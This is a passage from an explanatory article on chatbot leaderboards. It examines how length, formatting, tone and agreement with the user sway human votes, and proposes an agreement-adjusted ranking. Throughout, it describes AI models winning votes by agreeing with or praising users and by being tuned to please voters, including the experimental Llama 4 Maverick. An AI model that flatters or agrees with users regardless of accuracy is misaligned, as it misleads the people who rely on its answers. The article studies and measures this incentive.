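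Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early score published to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the two models turn out to differ. This rule stops a company from advertising one model with votes cast for another, but a company can still release a model tuned to please voters.

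In the same month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into five categories of tone, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or highly encouraging). The table gives the coefficients from the full regression and from a version without length and formatting.

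| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Emoji made almost no difference by themselves. Positive tones helped answers win votes, but controlling for length and formatting cut the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third. Enthusiastic answers seem to have won some of their votes by being longer or better formatted. The post doesn't give units for the tone coefficients, so unlike the length coefficient, they can't be converted into win rates.

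Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. This is consistent with the suspicion that tone had helped the experimental model, but the adjustment also included length and formatting, so tone may not explain all of the change.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues also published unadjusted win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, though these figures may partly reflect a tendency of better models to write more cheerfully. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and prefer an answer that does so, even though it neither praises them nor agrees with them.

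Caoui (2025) found a similar pattern in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, an independent analysis of Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Voters preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. Neither style control nor sentiment control has a feature for tentative wording, so if a model hedges whenever it contradicts a user, any votes it loses for hedging still lower its adjusted score.

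### Which adjustments Arena applies now

Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. It still uses the four original features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues said that sentiment control would soon be added to every category, but Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 does not list this change.

The ranking of models that search the web is an exception. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on these models differently and made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking, without style control, the default. For text, images, search and documents, Arena publishes historical scores both with and without style control.

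In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles. These votes showed two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena added a feature for each bias to the equation so that the coefficients would account for it. An adjustment for agreement could work the same way, and the public software accepts extra features of this kind.

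### Three other leaderboards

| Leaderboard | Who judges | What it adjusts for |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval (2024) | A language model | Length |
| SEAL Showdown (2025) | Users of a chat application, in mid-conversation | Length, Markdown formatting and loading time |
| compar:IA | Visitors to a French government site | Length and formatting |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, by Dubois and colleagues, came a few months before Arena's style control and influenced it. A language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A regression then predicts the result of each comparison from the chatbot, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The effect of length levels off, so extremely long answers don't keep getting a larger advantage. The researchers calculate the adjusted win rate by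 setting the length term to zero and predicting every comparison again.

Adjusting the automatic judge's scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena had no style control at the time, so its scores still favored longer answers. The higher correlation shows that the adjusted scores predicted human votes better, but it doesn't show that either ranking measured quality alone.

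Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into the company's chat application. The application occasionally offers users a comparison between the model they are using and an unnamed opponent. The leaderboard's equation has an extra term for the model already in use. It adjusts for length using the raw difference in token count between the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count the same in short and long answers.

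An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the one it was compared with won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users see a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, but the slower answers may also have been better. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from joint second to seventh. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

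The public version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked last of 13 models on this leaderboard before adjustment and 12th after it. The experimental version ranked ninth on Arena, but the two sites had different users and rival models, so the gap doesn't show how much the customisation affected its rank.

### Whether formatting is part of quality

Zilinskas and colleagues' September 2026 analysis of compar:IA uses 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. It shows how much the estimated effect of a style feature depends on the other features in the equation. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only formatting feature in the equation, 19% higher when the other formatting features were included, and 11% higher when length and language features were added too. In an otherwise even match, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of votes.

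Adjusting for style can also change a model's rank substantially. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. With the study's fullest adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues argue that these movements don't show which ranking is better. Style control removes a bias if formatting sways voters whatever the content, but if better models organise their answers more clearly, it removes part of what makes them better. Models that formatted more heavily tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.60), but both explanations predict that.

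Scores on tests that involve no voting offer a partial check on whether formatting mostly biases votes. If it does, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to those scores. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, the rank correlation between the index and the leaderboard was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the fullest adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation on all seven test collections that had enough models. Each drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the adjustment improves the match. However, these tests mostly measure technical ability, and a well-organised answer may help a reader in ways they don't capture.

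The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Adjusting for agreement would raise a similar problem, because removing all the votes won by agreeing would penalise models for agreeing with users who are right.

### Why an adjusted score can still contain the premium

Sentiment control comes closest to measuring agreement, but tone and agreement are different properties. These invented replies to a supporter of the four-day week show how they can come apart:

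| Reply | Agrees with the user | Likely tone category |
|---|---|---|
| "Great topic! I'd be wary, though, because clients may need you on Fridays." | No | Positive |
| "Yes. A shorter week would make recruitment easier." | Yes | Neutral |
| "Absolutely, what a brilliant plan!" | Yes | Very positive |
| "That wouldn't work. Clients need replies on Fridays." | No | Neutral or negative |

The tone classifier is instructed to ignore the user's messages completely, so it can't detect which replies agree with them. Its categories overlap with praise, though, since "highly encouraging" answers count as very positive and "mildly critical" ones as negative. Adjusting for tone would probably remove part of the advantage from praise and some of the penalty for blunt disagreement. It would leave any advantage that a flat agreement has over an equally flat objection. When agreeing makes an answer warmer,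 tone is a mediator, so the adjustment removes part of agreement's total effect.

Any influence on votes that the listed features don't capture goes into β. Suppose two models are equally accurate and write equally long, equally cheerful answers, but one agrees with its users more often. If voters reward agreement, that model gets the higher adjusted score, and the equation has no term that separates out the effect of agreement.

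The voter's own opinion is also missing from the data. LMArena's public dataset of 140,000 conversations records the vote, the full text, style counts and categories such as mathematics, but has no field for what the voter believes. The French site doesn't require an account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*), so there is no profile to consult. On both sites the voter normally wrote the prompt, so an opinion stated there is the voter's own. When the prompt states no opinion, a researcher can't tell whether an answer agreed with the voter.

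### An agreement-adjusted leaderboard

A leaderboard could estimate the premium and remove it with data that Arena already publishes. No arena appears to have done so. The procedure would have five steps:

1. Keep only the first vote in each conversation, so that an earlier winning answer can't influence both models.
2. Have a grader read the user's messages without the answers, and record any claim, opinion, plan or self-assessment that the user holds. Requests to argue for an assigned side don't count.
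3. Label each one as valid, contested or invalid.
4. Code how far each answer agrees and, separately, how much it praises the user. The grader shouldn't see the vote or the models' names.
5. Add these codes to the style-control equation.

The equation, in log-odds, becomes:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + style terms + α × g + δ × (g × v) + π × p

Here g is 1 if A agrees with the user more than B does, −1 if B agrees more, and 0 if they agree equally or the user gave no opinion. The validity code v is 1 for a valid claim, 0 for a contested one and −1 for an invalid one. The code p is defined like g, but for praise instead of agreement.

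With this coding, α is the agreement premium and δ is the value of being correct, the a and c of the earlier experiments on right and wrong users. The invented values of 0.2 for α and 0.4 for δ would give these results between otherwise equal answers:

| The user's claim | Advantage of the more agreeable answer | It wins |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 64.6% |
| Contested | 0.2 | 55.0% |
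| Invalid | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 45.0% |

Including the interaction keeps rewards for accuracy out of α, but it also removes them from the models' scores, and leaderboard scores should reflect accuracy. A second fit restores this credit to each model's β by leaving out the interaction and holding α, π and the style coefficients at their first estimates.

The style terms may also need separate coefficients for battles where the user gives an opinion. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 64% higher odds of winning on politics and government, compared with 22% over all topics. Estimates for single topics are uncertain, but if these are right, a shared coefficient would understate the association between bold text and winning in political battles by 0.29 in log-odds per standard deviation. If agreeing answers in those battles also used more bold text, the estimated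 effect of agreement would include some of that difference.

If claims and differences in agreeability were as common as in the samples graded by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, only about 15,000 to 24,000 of Arena's 140,000 conversations would help to estimate α, and removing ties and later votes would lower that number further. The leaderboard should publish the actual count, broken down by validity, alongside the adjusted scores.

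With 15,000 evenly matched battles, the margin of error for α would be about 0.03, small enough to detect a premium of 0.2. If a tenth of the battles involved invalid claims, the margin for that group would be about 0.10. Grading errors would be a bigger concern, because they could make α too small, which would leave part of the premium in the models' scores.

The adjustment might barely change the overall ranking. Suppose the answers differ in agreeability in 15% of battles, one model gives the more agreeable answer in 80% of those, and α is 0.2. The model's average advantage is then 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.018 in log-odds, or about 3 points on the leaderboard, compared with 41 for a standard deviation of length. In a ranking based only on the battles where agreeability differs, the same model would gain about 21 points. A separate category for prompts that contain an opinion, like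 the existing ones for coding and creative writing, would show the effect much more clearly than a correction to the main score.

That category would still miss opinions that users hold but don't write down. An arena could record some of them by asking a random sample of visitors what they think about the issue they raised before it shows the answers. However, being asked might make people judge the answers with their own position more firmly in mind.
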